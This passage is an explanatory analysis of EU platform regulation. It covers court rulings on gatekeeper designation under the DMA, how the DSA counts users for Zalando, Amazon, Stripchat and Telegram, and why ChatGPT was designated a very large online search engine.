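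The Commission had accepted that Apple's operating systems for phones and tablets were separate services, and the judges saw no inconsistency with its treatment of app stores. They reasoned that an operating system controls the basic functions of a particular device, whereas the DMA's definition of an app store doesn't depend on the device.

These definitions had a strange result for the iPad. Its app store was counted as part of a service that met the thresholds, but its operating system was counted separately and fell below them.

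### Bringing in iPadOS from below

On 5 September 2023, the Commission designated Apple's other services and opened an investigation into iPadOS, which it designated just under eight months later. iPadOS had about 11 times the required number of business users. Its number of end users was close to the 45 million threshold, and the Commission expected it to grow.

It also found that iPad owners were locked in, because Apple used its wider ecosystem to discourage them from switching to other tablets. Developers couldn't easily leave either, because iPad owners were a large group of paying customers and some types of app, such as games, depended on them.

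This is roughly how legislators meant qualitative designation to work, and eight months is well within the 12 that the law allows. But iPadOS was an easy case. It missed one threshold narrowly, and it belonged to a company that was already a gatekeeper and already had to follow the rules for a very similar system on the iPhone. The record says much less about how the Commission would deal with a company that had no designated services and was far below the thresholds. (It has since used the same route to investigate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.)

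### What can companies challenge in court?

Apple also used its case to challenge the DMA's rule that gatekeepers must let other companies' products work with their operating systems. It argued that the rule disproportionately interferes with its right to property. The judges refused to consider this argument, holding that a designation decision settles only whether a company is a gatekeeper and that the duties follow from the law itself. Apple could still challenge the rule later, for example if the Commission ordered it to take specific measures.

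Because designation is separate from the duties it triggers, a company that objects mainly to a duty can't contest it by disputing its designation. It has to wait until the Commission applies the duty in a separate decision. Apple wouldn't have to break the rule to get such a decision, though, because it can ask the Commission to specify what compliance requires.

The judges dismissed Apple's iMessage challenge for a related reason. Apple had avoided designation for iMessage but still wanted to overturn the Commission's finding that it was a messaging service covered by the DMA. Apple feared that rivals would use the finding to ask for designation later. The judges held that the finding had no binding effect, because duties apply only to services on the gatekeeper list, and that the Commission would have to examine iMessage afresh in any future review. Apple therefore can't get a court ruling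 on whether the DMA covers iMessage unless iMessage is designated.

Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Rejects Apple’s Appeal on its Designation Decision* describes the Apple judgment as another sign of the court's deference to the Commission's reasoning. In the three judgments, the companies won on only one service, Marketplace.

The designation cases don't seem to have delayed the law. The first gatekeepers had to comply with the main obligations by 7 March 2024 whether or not they were in court, and the judgments on Meta and Apple came more than two years later. Some critics think the companies sue mainly to gain time, and one told Courthouse News that Meta challenges almost every EU decision to delay and frustrate the law. But slow courts can also work against a company, as they did with Marketplace.

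### How Marketplace got off the list

Marketplace is the part of Facebook where people advertise things for sale. It could be a core platform service only if businesses used it to offer goods or services to consumers. Meta said it was for sales between private individuals. But businesses could list products through personal profiles, and Meta had no official way of identifying those businesses.

The Commission therefore relied on a measure similar to one Meta had used internally to find "power sellers". It treated a user as a business if they had created at least 28 listings in a month, with at least 80% in the same category. According to Meta's figures, more than 100,000 users met this definition in each year from 2020 to 2022, over ten times the threshold.

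On 31 July 2023, four weeks after notifying the Commission, Meta introduced a limit of 20 listings a month in each category, with a lower limit of five for vehicles, car parts and property. Eighty per cent of 28 is more than 22, so nobody who kept to the limit could still be a power seller. By this measure, Marketplace went from more than 100,000 business users to none, though a furniture dealer could presumably still have listed 20 sofas every month without being counted.

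The Commission designated Marketplace anyway that September. It wrote that someone with 20 furniture listings a month could still be a business user "depending on the factual circumstances", but didn't say which circumstances mattered. It also described the new limits as future changes, although Meta had told it a month earlier that they were in force. It maintained that it only had to consider the years 2020 to 2022.

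The EU General Court annulled this part of the decision in June 2026. The judges agreed that the user thresholds cover the previous three financial years. But before the Commission applies them, it must classify the service using the facts on the day of its decision. The Commission had conceded this point by the hearing.

The judges found that the Commission had chosen a measure by which Marketplace had no businesses, and hadn't explained why it thought they were still there. They did not find that businesses had left. In court, the Commission argued that a user could still post 240 listings a year in one category, and that a single listing could offer many items. Both points are sensible, but the Commission had made neither in its decision.

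Meta could do this because it controlled the design of the service and the data the Commission used to measure it. Any regulator that counts users will face a similar problem, since only the company has the records. The count would have been harder to escape by changing one rule if the Commission had used a second measure, such as each seller's earnings, or if the decision had briefly addressed sellers who stayed just below the limit.

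The Commission's dependence on company data has also worked in its favour. At the Commission's request, Meta estimated the number of businesses on Messenger over three years by extrapolating from one week in September 2020. Meta later complained that this was too little data. The judges replied that counting users is the company's job, that Meta had supplied the figures itself, and that it hadn't offered a better estimate. Even a 50% error wouldn't have changed the outcome for Messenger, which was far above the threshold of 10,000 business users, but it could for a service near the threshold.

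Meta took further steps in December 2023 and January 2024 to keep businesses off Marketplace, and asked the Commission in March 2024 to reconsider. The Commission removed Marketplace from the list on 23 April 2025, after finding that the service had fewer than 10,000 business users. Meta remained a gatekeeper for its other services.

If businesses really had stopped using Marketplace, Meta no longer had power over them there, and the DMA had no reason to apply. The DMA prohibits splitting up a service, but turning business customers away altogether is different, so it would be wrong to call this simple evasion. However, those businesses lost a free place to advertise, which is an odd result for a law meant to protect them.

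Marketplace came off the list about 13 months after Meta requested its removal, while the process of adding it had taken nine weeks. It was subject to the DMA's duties from 7 March 2024 until its removal, under a decision that the court later annulled.

Desmarais and Hajdari (2026), in *EU court partially sides with Meta*, describe the annulment as largely procedural, since the Commission had already removed the service from the designation. A Commission spokesperson called its impact "limited", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026). But the removal applied only from April 2025, while the annulment cancels the designation from the beginning and could be the basis for a damages claim.

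## How does the DSA count users, and what have companies disputed?

Most companies that contested gatekeeper status argued that their services weren't important enough to justify it. They can't make that argument under the DSA, where only user numbers matter. Companies have instead disputed how their users are counted, and Amazon has also disputed whether legislators could rely on user numbers.

### From a user count to a designation

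Under Article 24, online platforms and search engines had to publish their average number of monthly active recipients in the EU by 17 February 2023, and they must publish an update at least every six months. Each figure is an average over the previous six months. Small companies don't have to publish the figure, but they must give it to a regulator on request.

The DSA defines an active recipient of a platform as someone who asks it to host information or is exposed to information on its interface. Under recital 77, people don't have to click, comment or buy anything to count, so someone who watches a video without an account counts just as much as the person who posted it. For a search engine, the DSA counts the people who make queries and see the results. It doesn't count the owners of indexed websites, although the DMA does.

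Companies should count each person once where possible, even if that person uses both the website and the app. But the DSA doesn't require them to track anyone, and without tracking they often can't tell whether a phone and a laptop belong to the same person. The European Commission's list of designated services, updated in July 2026, shows 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out site visits for LinkedIn. One person can make many visits, so adding the two figures doesn't give the number of people.

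The European Commission must reset the threshold of 45 million users to a tenth of the EU's population if that population rises or falls by at least 5% (roughly 22 million people) from its 2020 level. Legislators also asked the Commission to report on designation by November 2025 so that they could change the threshold early if necessary.

Under Article 33, the Commission can base a designation on the company's published figure, on data it requests from the company, or on "any other information available". When the published figure is clear, the process can be quick. Amazon announced on 17 February 2023 that its shopping site was above the threshold. The Commission sent Amazon its preliminary findings five days later and had placed the site in the top tier by 25 April.

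The DSA sets no deadline for the Commission to designate a platform. According to Brussels Signal's *WhatsApp faces tougher DSA rules while most porn sites do not* (2025), WhatsApp had reported more than 45 million users by February 2025. The Commission didn't designate it until January 2026. The count covered only Channels, the feature for broadcasting updates to a wide audience, because private messaging isn't an online platform under the DSA.

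The top-tier duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company. The company must assess its risks and pay for an audit at least once a year, and may have to change its service's design, terms or advertising to reduce the risks. It must also:

- give researchers access to data
- offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling
- publish a searchable archive of the advertisements it shows
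- set up an internal compliance department, publish transparency reports and pay the Commission a supervisory fee

The designation rules differ from the DMA's in almost every respect:

| | DMA | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | End users, business users, and turnover or market value | Active recipients |
| Period above the user threshold | Three financial years | An average over six months |
| Deadline for the Commission | 45 working days, longer with an investigation | None |
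| Rebuttal | Possible in exceptional cases | None on the ground of low risk |
| Time to comply | Six months | Four months |
| Removal | After a substantial change in the facts, or on review | After an uninterrupted year below the threshold |

Haberdale, the invented furniture marketplace, would enter the DSA's top tier long before it became a gatekeeper. Suppose it published an average user count of 47 million in February 2029. If the Commission moved as fast as it did with Amazon, the top-tier duties would apply by the end of August 2029, more than two years before Haberdale's DMA deadline in November 2031.

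A single good month could also matter more under the DSA. If Haberdale had 44 million users a month for five months and 80 million in the sixth, its average would be 50 million. If a surprise television hit caused the peak, Haberdale could leave that month out under the DMA's Annex, but the DSA has no equivalent rule.

### Why all of Zalando's visitors counted

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets outside sellers use its site through a "Partner Programme". It reported 83.3 million active recipients, and the Commission designated it in April 2023. Zalando then brought the first court challenge by a company under the DSA, according to RTÉ.

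Its argument was that the DSA covers platforms that host other people's information, so only people who saw the outside sellers' products should count. It estimated their number at about 30 million, based on the value of sales under the Partner Programme. (RPC's *European Commission dismisses Zalando's VLOP appeal under the Digital Services Act* gives the figure as 31 million.)

In September 2025 the General Court accepted the first half of this argument. It held that Zalando is an online platform only for the Partner Programme, not for its own retail business, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU. The judges rejected Zalando's claim that checking and editing the sellers' descriptions meant it wasn't a platform even for the Partner Programme. They found that the information still came from the sellers, Courthouse News reports.

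But the judges upheld the full count of 83 million. Anyone who sees a product's name, picture or description counts as an active recipient, whether or not they buy it. Zalando and outside sellers also sold some of the same items, and each of these items had a single product page with the same pictures and text. Shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing, for example, a size, according to the German version of the EU Court of Justice's press release.

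Zalando couldn't separate the visitors who had seen outside sellers' information from those who hadn't. The judges reasoned that the Commission could therefore treat all of them as having seen it, as quoted by Euronews (2025).

A rough calculation shows why sales are a poor guide to exposure. Thirty million is about 36% of 83.3 million. If 36% of the products people look at come from outside sellers, and visitors pick products at random, someone who looks at two products has a 59% chance of seeing at least one from an outside seller. That gives about 49 million people, which is above the threshold. If everyone looks at ten products, the number is about 82 million. Real shoppers don't browse at random, and some may look at only one brand, but Zalando's estimate would be right only if nearly everyone looked at a single product.

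The outcome is probably right for Zalando, but the same rule could be harsh on other companies. A retailer with 60 million visitors and a few hundred items from outside sellers might end up in the top tier because it couldn't show which visitors had looked at those items. It would have a reason to keep better records, or to move the outside sellers to a separate part of its site.

The judges also dismissed Zalando's claims that the designation rules breached legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality, according to eucrim's summary. Zalando still reports its numbers separately, and the Commission's July 2026 list gives 74.5 million for retail and 26.8 million for third-party content. If only the third-party figure counted, Zalando would be far below the threshold. Its appeal to the Court of Justice was pending in October 2026, according to law professor Steve Peers's *Digital Services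 Act: summary and links* (2026).

### Can a shop be a systemic risk?

Amazon argued that the threshold itself was unlawful, because it imposed costly duties on online marketplaces that don't cause systemic risks. It never disputed its user numbers, which the Commission now lists as 181.3 million. In a statement quoted in The Star's *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label* (2025), Amazon said the top tier was meant for very large companies that earn their money mainly from advertising and distribute speech and information. Advertising made up only 7% of revenue at the Amazon company that sued.

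The EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) first addresses the meaning of "systemic". Amazon argued that marketplaces, unlike banks, aren't so closely connected that one failure can spread to the others, so they aren't part of a system and can't create systemic risks. The judges replied that the DSA uses the word for risks to society as a whole that arise because a service reaches a large part of the population, whether or not problems can spread between services.

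Amazon also said that the reviews and advertisements on its site are mostly about products, so they don't threaten elections, public health or children's rights. The judges pointed to Amazon's own advertising rules, which ban political campaigning, religious advocacy and pictures of children cycling without helmets. Amazon had also accepted that people could sell illegal products on marketplaces, and didn't dispute that its own site had some illegal content.

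Its better argument was that small marketplaces are more dangerous because large ones have a reputation to protect. The judges answered that effective checks in the past don't rule out future harm as long as the site still has 45 million users, so a good safety record is not a defence.

Both sides could be right about the facts. Suppose 1% of users on a small marketplace see a dangerous product, compared with 0.1% on Amazon (both rates are invented). A small site with a million users then exposes 10,000 people, while Amazon exposes about 181,000. But 20 such small sites would together expose 200,000. The DSA covers small sites through its basic duties for all marketplaces, and uses the top tier for single services that can affect a great many people.

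Amazon also asked why an online shop that sells only its own goods is excluded from the top tier. The judges explained that such a shop publishes its own information, while several million sellers use Amazon. A platform doesn't necessarily know everything its users post, and the DSA protects it from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about.

A related complaint was that the threshold doesn't account for platforms that operate in a single country. Only four of the EU's 27 members (Germany, France, Italy and Spain) have more than 45 million people, so in the other 23 a platform could reach every resident and stay out of the top tier. The judges thought such platforms were less likely to cause risks for the EU as a whole. That follows from the law's focus on the EU level, but it doesn't address the risk to a small country where everyone uses the same local service.

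Finally, Amazon argued that legislators could have borrowed from the DMA by using qualitative criteria or a presumption that companies can rebut. It said this would have added little work because so few platforms are this large. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria before it proposed the DSA, but rejected them because a case-by-case approach would be slower, costlier and less certain. Amazon didn't dispute that the process would take longer and cost more. The judges found this decisive because such a process would delay the duties and use up resources the Commission needs for supervision.

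The DMA's record only partly supports this reasoning. The Commission decided the simpler gatekeeper rebuttals in nine or ten weeks, about as long as it took to designate Amazon under the DSA, but the harder cases took seven months or more.

The judges gave legislators wide discretion and would have intervened only if the threshold was "manifestly inappropriate". Their ruling means that a plain user count is lawful, not that it is the best way to find risky services. Later fines under the DSA are some evidence that marketplaces belong in the top tier. The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million that July.

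Amazon has appealed, and the Commission has filed a cross-appeal, according to Peers. Earlier in the case, Amazon won a temporary suspension of the duty to publish its advertising archive, but the Court of Justice overturned the suspension in March 2024.

### Who does the counting?

Meta and TikTok had more success when they challenged their supervisory fees. The Commission charges these fees to recover the cost of supervising the top tier, and divides the cost in proportion to each service's active recipients. A company's fee can't exceed 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income, the amount Meta and TikTok had to pay for 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A very popular service may therefore pay nothing if its owner makes a loss.

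Before the cap applies, each company's fee depends on other companies' user counts as well as its own. If three services have 50, 100 and 150 million users, the largest pays half of the total. If it reported only 75 million, its share would fall to a third, and the share of the service with 100 million would rise from 33% to 44%.

The companies' published figures weren't good enough for this because the companies had used different methods and data sources, and some claimed their figures were confidential. The Commission therefore used estimates from Sensor Tower and Similarweb, which measure app and web traffic, and applied the same method to every service.

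TikTok objected that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures and had in effect created a second official user count, different from the one used for designation. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted that a common method was reasonable, since the fee depends on how services compare with each other, and found that the Commission was free to use outside data.

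The judges held that "active recipient" must have the same meaning throughout the DSA. They also held that the method for counting recipients was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member governments can block. The Commission had instead attached the method to its individual fee decisions.

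The judges annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Meta and TikTok on 10 September 2025. To avoid a sudden shortfall in the Commission's budget, they kept the fees in force until the Commission fixes the problem, for up to 12 months after the judgments become final. According to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), a Commission spokesperson described this as a formal correction, and Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024.

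The sums are small for companies of this size, but the cases exposed a gap in the DSA. It relies on a single number but has no equivalent of the DMA's Annex to set out how to calculate it, and the Commission had designated platforms for more than two years without a binding method. At the hearing, the Commission said a detailed method in a delegated act would be "counter-productive" because it might need updating every year. The judges answered that legislators had given the Commission the power to adopt such acts precisely because markets and technology change.

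### How Stripchat left the top tier

Pornography sites have disputed their user counts more than any other group. Pornhub first reported a figure below the threshold, but the Commission rejected it, according to Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU's DSA*. The Commission designated Pornhub, XVideos and Stripchat in December 2023 and XNXX in July 2024. In early 2025 all four reported a drop in users, and only XNXX was still above the threshold by its own count.

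Only Stripchat has left the top tier. It applied for removal after its user numbers had stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year, heise online reports. The Commission ended the designation on 27 May 2025, and the top-tier duties stopped four months later. Stripchat must still follow the DSA's general rules, including those on protecting minors, under the supervision of the Cypriot regulator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*. Pornhub, XVideos and XNXX remained on the Commission's list in July 2026. Pornhub's entry was based on the Commission's own assessment that it had more than 45 million users.

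The Commission still investigated Stripchat's conduct from before the removal. It opened proceedings against Stripchat and the other three sites on the same day it ended the designation, and it issued preliminary findings against Stripchat in March 2026.

This may help explain why Stripchat's owner, Technius, continued its court case against a designation that no longer applied. Brandstätter (2025) reported that Technius told the judges in November 2025 that new data showed Stripchat should never have been in the top tier. If Technius had won, the designation would have been cancelled retroactively, as it was for Facebook Marketplace under the DMA. Technius has also sued over a supervisory fee that the Commission set in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees to Stripchat*.

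The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 supported the Commission, arguing in *EU Court of Justice* that it has a responsibility to investigate any attempt by a platform to avoid designation. In October 2026 the General Court rejected Technius's challenge. According to InfoEUROPA's case summary, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), the judges accepted that the company still had a legal interest in the outcome even though the designation had ended. Peers reports that similar challenges by the other three sites were still pending.

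### Telegram's missing number

The messaging app Telegram reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024 (Foo, 2024, *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion*). A 10% increase would have taken it over the threshold. In its next update, that August, Telegram gave no number but wrote that "some non-essential elements" of its services might qualify as online platforms, and that these had "significantly fewer than 45 million" active recipients.

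The Commission doubted Telegram's numbers and asked for a precise figure, according to The European Conservative's *Telegram Facing Greater Scrutiny from Brussels*. The Commission was also gathering data from web traffic firms. Bloomberg's *EU builds case to place Telegram under stricter content scrutiny* (2024) cites a Similarweb estimate of 50.7 million monthly users in seven EU countries, counting only Android phones.

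That estimate doesn't prove that Telegram under-reported, because it includes people who only sent private messages, and the DSA counts only those who used the app's public features. Similarly, only 51.7 million of WhatsApp's users counted when the Commission assessed Channels. But only Telegram knows how many people open its public channels.

Under the DSA, the Commission can demand that a company provide its user count and explain how it calculated it, or use outside data to designate a platform. A company that supplies misleading information can be fined up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover, compared with up to 6% for breaking the DSA's main rules. The fee judgments may make the Commission more cautious about relying on traffic estimates, although the judges objected to where it had set out its method, not to the data.

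Telegram wasn't on the Commission's list in July 2026. Its legal representative is in Belgium, so the Belgian regulator supervises it, according to the Commission's written answer to the European Parliament. Other companies also avoid giving an exact user count. Discord, a chat service, said in February 2026 only that it was "well below 45 million".

Roblox, a gaming platform, declared 46.6 million EU users, 1.6 million above the threshold. The Commission designated it in August 2026, along with Reddit, which had declared 57.2 million, and ChatGPT, which the Commission classified as a search engine. The three companies have until the end of December 2026 to meet their new duties, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

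## Why was ChatGPT designated as a search engine, and how much of it is covered?

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in the DSA's top tier. Its developer, OpenAI, reports a user count only for ChatGPT search, the web search feature it launched in October 2024.

| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
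| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures are from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest is from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The service was 3.7 million users short of the threshold in March 2025 and had nearly three times the threshold six months later.

OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission designated ChatGPT just over ten months later, on 31 August 2026. The same step took under ten weeks for Amazon's shopping site. ChatGPT became the third search engine in the tier. The other two, according to Rijo, are Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million.

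OpenAI has four months to comply, until January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Some press reports, including MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), put the deadline at the end of November, a month too early.

### Why did it take ten months?

ChatGPT had enough users to be designated, even if the true figure was 60% lower than the one OpenAI published. The harder question for the Commission was what kind of service ChatGPT was. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether an AI assistant could be a search engine, given that the DSA predates the mainstream use of chatbots.

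Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told members of the European Parliament in February 2026 that she aimed to finish the Commission's assessment of ChatGPT in the first quarter of the year. A Commission source told Stieffatre (2026), in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, that ChatGPT was likely to be treated as a search engine because it could direct people to websites, and that the conclusion would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. But the Commission was still working on the assessment in late April, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*. The DSA sets no deadline for designation, so missing the target had no legal consequences.

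The delay is a little odd, because the Commission and OpenAI's own transparency reports had both treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines since 2024, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Political caution may have contributed. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that the US government was preparing a trade investigation over the EU's platform laws at the time, but there is no direct evidence that this slowed the decision.

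### Can a service that writes answers be a search engine?

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" by entering queries on any subject, and returns "results in any format" containing related information. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the full definition.

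Supporters of the designation rely mainly on the phrase "any format" in the legal definition of a search engine. If a search engine can return links, pictures or maps, it can presumably return a written summary. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) adds that ChatGPT search uses outside search providers, links to live websites, and can serve as a browser's default search engine. The definition requires a service to search "in principle" all websites, which allows for some gaps. Website owners can opt out of ChatGPT's search results, but they can also opt out of Google's, and Google indexes only a fraction of the web.

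They also cite recital 119 of the AI Act, which describes how a chatbot can provide a search engine by searching the web and combining what it finds into a single answer. The recital shows that EU legislators thought a chatbot could meet the DSA's definition of a search engine, although a recital in a later law can't change that definition.

The main objection is that ChatGPT may not be an "intermediary service". The DSA's intermediaries transmit, temporarily store or host information that comes from other people. Marco Bassini, a law scholar at Tilburg University, argues in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that an intermediary is supposed to stay essentially neutral towards content, whereas a chatbot seems to create most of its output. Compiling other people's material can become editing, and it is hard to say at what point a chatbot is doing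 so. Bassini still thinks the open wording on format favours accepting ChatGPT as a search engine.

Tobias Mast, a legal researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), thinks the classification is reasonable but that the law fits ChatGPT imperfectly. Search engines are already a special case in a law built around third-party content, and chatbots are even more of one because they also produce their own content.

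When ChatGPT searches the web, supporters of treating it as a search engine have the better argument. Google and Bing now place AI-written summaries in their results, and it would be hard to count those summaries as part of a search engine if writing an answer disqualified a service.

The argument is much weaker when ChatGPT answers from what the model learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse would include those answers too, because a model's stored knowledge works somewhat like an index and meets the same need for information. But the definition requires searches of websites, and a model that answers from memory doesn't perform any. Recital 119 likewise covers a chatbot only "to the extent that" it searches. The DSA's rule on who counts as a user of a search engine refers to "indexed" information, which Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge is a potential problem for their view.

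No court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI by February 2026, according to Verfassungsblog. OpenAI doesn't appear to have challenged the designation, though new cases can take weeks to become public. Companies have a little over two months to bring such a case, so the deadline probably passed in November 2026. A challenge would have been awkward for OpenAI because it had reported its user numbers under the rules for search engines.

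### What does "hybrid service" mean?

The Commission has given only two sentences of public reasoning. It says that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission had not published the full decision by 3 September, when Leibniz-HBI released Mast's comments.

"Hybrid" here seems to mean a product that both searches the web and holds conversations that don't need the web. The DSA sets no separate duties for hybrids, so calling ChatGPT a hybrid doesn't settle which rules apply to its conversations. Brandstätter reports that a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament had already asked the Commission whether search and chat were one service or two, and whether splitting them would leave gaps.

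The designation names ChatGPT as a whole, but both the user count and the legal argument are based on its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision doesn't appear to separate the functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. The Zalando judgment suggests a similar reading, because the General Court treated the retailer as a platform only for the part of its shop that outside sellers used.

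Stan (2026) gives the example of a local election in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. If someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, the answer should fall under the DSA. A conversation about whom to vote for may not, even though it could also contain misinformation. Because ChatGPT itself determines when to search, a user could move in and out of the regulated part several times in one conversation without noticing.

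The user count is also a poor measure of how much ChatGPT use involves search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of prompts. If every prompt had a 46% chance of triggering a search, someone who sent five in a month would have a 95% chance of triggering at least one and counting as a user. In practice, the chance varies between prompts, and some people probably never ask anything that needs the web. But most regular users could count even if more than half of their prompts involve no search.

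Lorente and Gardhouse would count all of ChatGPT's users, since search is available to everyone and the software determines when to use it. The Commission didn't need to decide this, because search users alone were 3.5 times the threshold. The question would matter for a smaller chatbot with, say, 60 million users, 40 million of whom used search, because it would meet the threshold only if all its users counted.

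### How far does the risk assessment reach?

Even if ordinary chat isn't part of the search engine, OpenAI may still have to examine it. Article 34 requires a designated company to assess systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its service "and its related systems", including algorithms. The Commission also says it gains powers to investigate the functions behind the service and "any related system".

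Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a related system. Even if that argument fails, they say, the assessment should cover the underlying model, because the way OpenAI trains and designs it affects the information people get from search. For example, a model that tends to play down dangerous symptoms could do so when it summarises a medical website as well as when it chats from memory. OpenAI would probably have to fix the model to remove the fault from search, which would also benefit people who only chat.

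This indirect route is less useful for risks that arise mainly in conversation. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night for months may become dependent on it without ever triggering a web search. Bassini expects that the Commission could require safeguards for users' mental well-being, possibly including emergency mechanisms for people at immediate risk. But its power to require them in ordinary chat depends on how it interprets "related systems", and perhaps on whether a court agrees.

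Several duties will need adapting to a chatbot:

- Besides its annual risk assessment, OpenAI must carry out one before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Slaughter and May expect this to demand more of AI companies than of older platforms, because their models and features change so often.
- The duty to offer recommendations without profiling matters only if ChatGPT has a recommendation system, and Bassini asks when a chatbot can be said to have one. If personalised answers count, the duty could affect a central part of the product.
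- The advertising archive will have to cover the advertisements that began appearing in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026.
- Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that researchers with access to OpenAI's data could examine how ChatGPT chooses and cites sources, and whether this costs news publishers readers.

These duties concern how ChatGPT affects the public. They may influence how OpenAI trains its next model, but they don't require OpenAI to assess that model before training it or using it internally.

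### Would the platform label have protected OpenAI?

The Commission's other option was to designate ChatGPT as a very large online platform. Stan argues that this would have given OpenAI a "safe harbour", the DSA's protection from liability for users' illegal content. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were other people's material.

The DSA's protection for hosted content covers information that users provide, whichever tier the service is in, so the search engine label probably doesn't change what is protected. Lorente and Gardhouse agree with Hacker and colleagues that ChatGPT's answers don't qualify, because a chatbot's text comes from the model and not from the user. But they think users' prompts do qualify, as do custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can share publicly.

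Custom GPTs could make ChatGPT a platform as well as a search engine. The safe harbour would then cover what users uploaded, but probably not what the model wrote. The Commission would also need a separate count of custom GPT users, which OpenAI hasn't published.

The search engine label doesn't clearly remove the protection either. The DSA sets different liability rules for services that transmit, temporarily store or host information, but it doesn't assign search engines to any of these groups. EU governments proposed giving search engines the protection for temporary storage, but the final law left this out. Courts therefore still have to decide whether OpenAI is liable for a defamatory answer. The Commission at least avoided suggesting that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content, as the platform label would have done.

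### Models and chatbots outside the designation

The DSA's duties apply to a service, so ChatGPT's designation doesn't cover the products other companies build on OpenAI's models. If a bank builds a help desk on one of those models, the bank's customers don't count as ChatGPT users, and the help desk is unlikely to be a search engine. One model could reach many people through a hundred such products with a million users each, without any of the products coming near the threshold.

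The Commission explained in October 2025 that a model can fall under the DSA if a company builds it into a service that is already in the law's top tier. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot in X's social network. In such cases, the duties fall on whoever runs the designated service, which may not be the company that trained the model.

A model that its developer uses only internally has no recipients to count, however capable it is. The "related systems" wording might cover such a model if it helped run ChatGPT, for example by filtering answers, but not if it only wrote code for OpenAI's researchers.

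Other public chatbots could follow ChatGPT into the top tier. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* expects the developers of any assistant with live web search to study the decision closely. At the end of August 2026, ChatGPT was the only standalone chatbot among the 28 designated services, and the Commission's list gives no user numbers for services outside the tier. A developer that doesn't think its chatbot is a platform or a search engine may not publish a user count, and outsiders then can't tell how close the chatbot is to 45 million users unless the Commission asks for the figure.

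## Can the DMA reach AI companies as it is written?

The DMA has its own list of services and its own conditions for gatekeepers, so ChatGPT's place in the DSA's top tier doesn't make OpenAI a gatekeeper. The list has ten categories, none of them for AI models or chatbots. EU legislators signed the law in September 2022, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The DMA can still apply to AI in three ways:

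- A gatekeeper builds AI into a service that the Commission has already designated.
- An AI product fits one of the listed categories, most plausibly virtual assistants or search engines.
- The Commission designates the cloud services on which developers train and run their models.

By early December 2026 the Commission was applying the DMA to AI inside designated services and seemed close to a decision on cloud computing. It had not designated any AI product in its own right.

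The Commission's first review of the DMA included a separate consultation on AI. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the law was fit for purpose and needed no amendment. The Commission left the list of services and the designation criteria unchanged, but it made AI a priority for monitoring and said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants.

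### AI inside designated services

When a gatekeeper adds AI to a designated service, its existing duties apply without a new designation. For example, Microsoft now lets people change the Copilot key on their keyboards to open another company's AI service instead of Microsoft's own assistant. The Commission has also discussed with gatekeepers how the ban on combining personal data without consent applies when they train AI models.

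In January 2026 the European Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do to comply with the DMA. One concerns access to Android's hardware and software features for outside developers, including those that make AI services. The other concerns Google's duty to share anonymised search data, such as queries and clicks, with rival search engines. The Commission wrote that these rivals might include AI chatbots that offer search.

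OpenAI could benefit if ChatGPT were classed as a search engine, because it could then ask for Google's data on fair terms. But ChatGPT would also start to count towards gatekeeper status for OpenAI.

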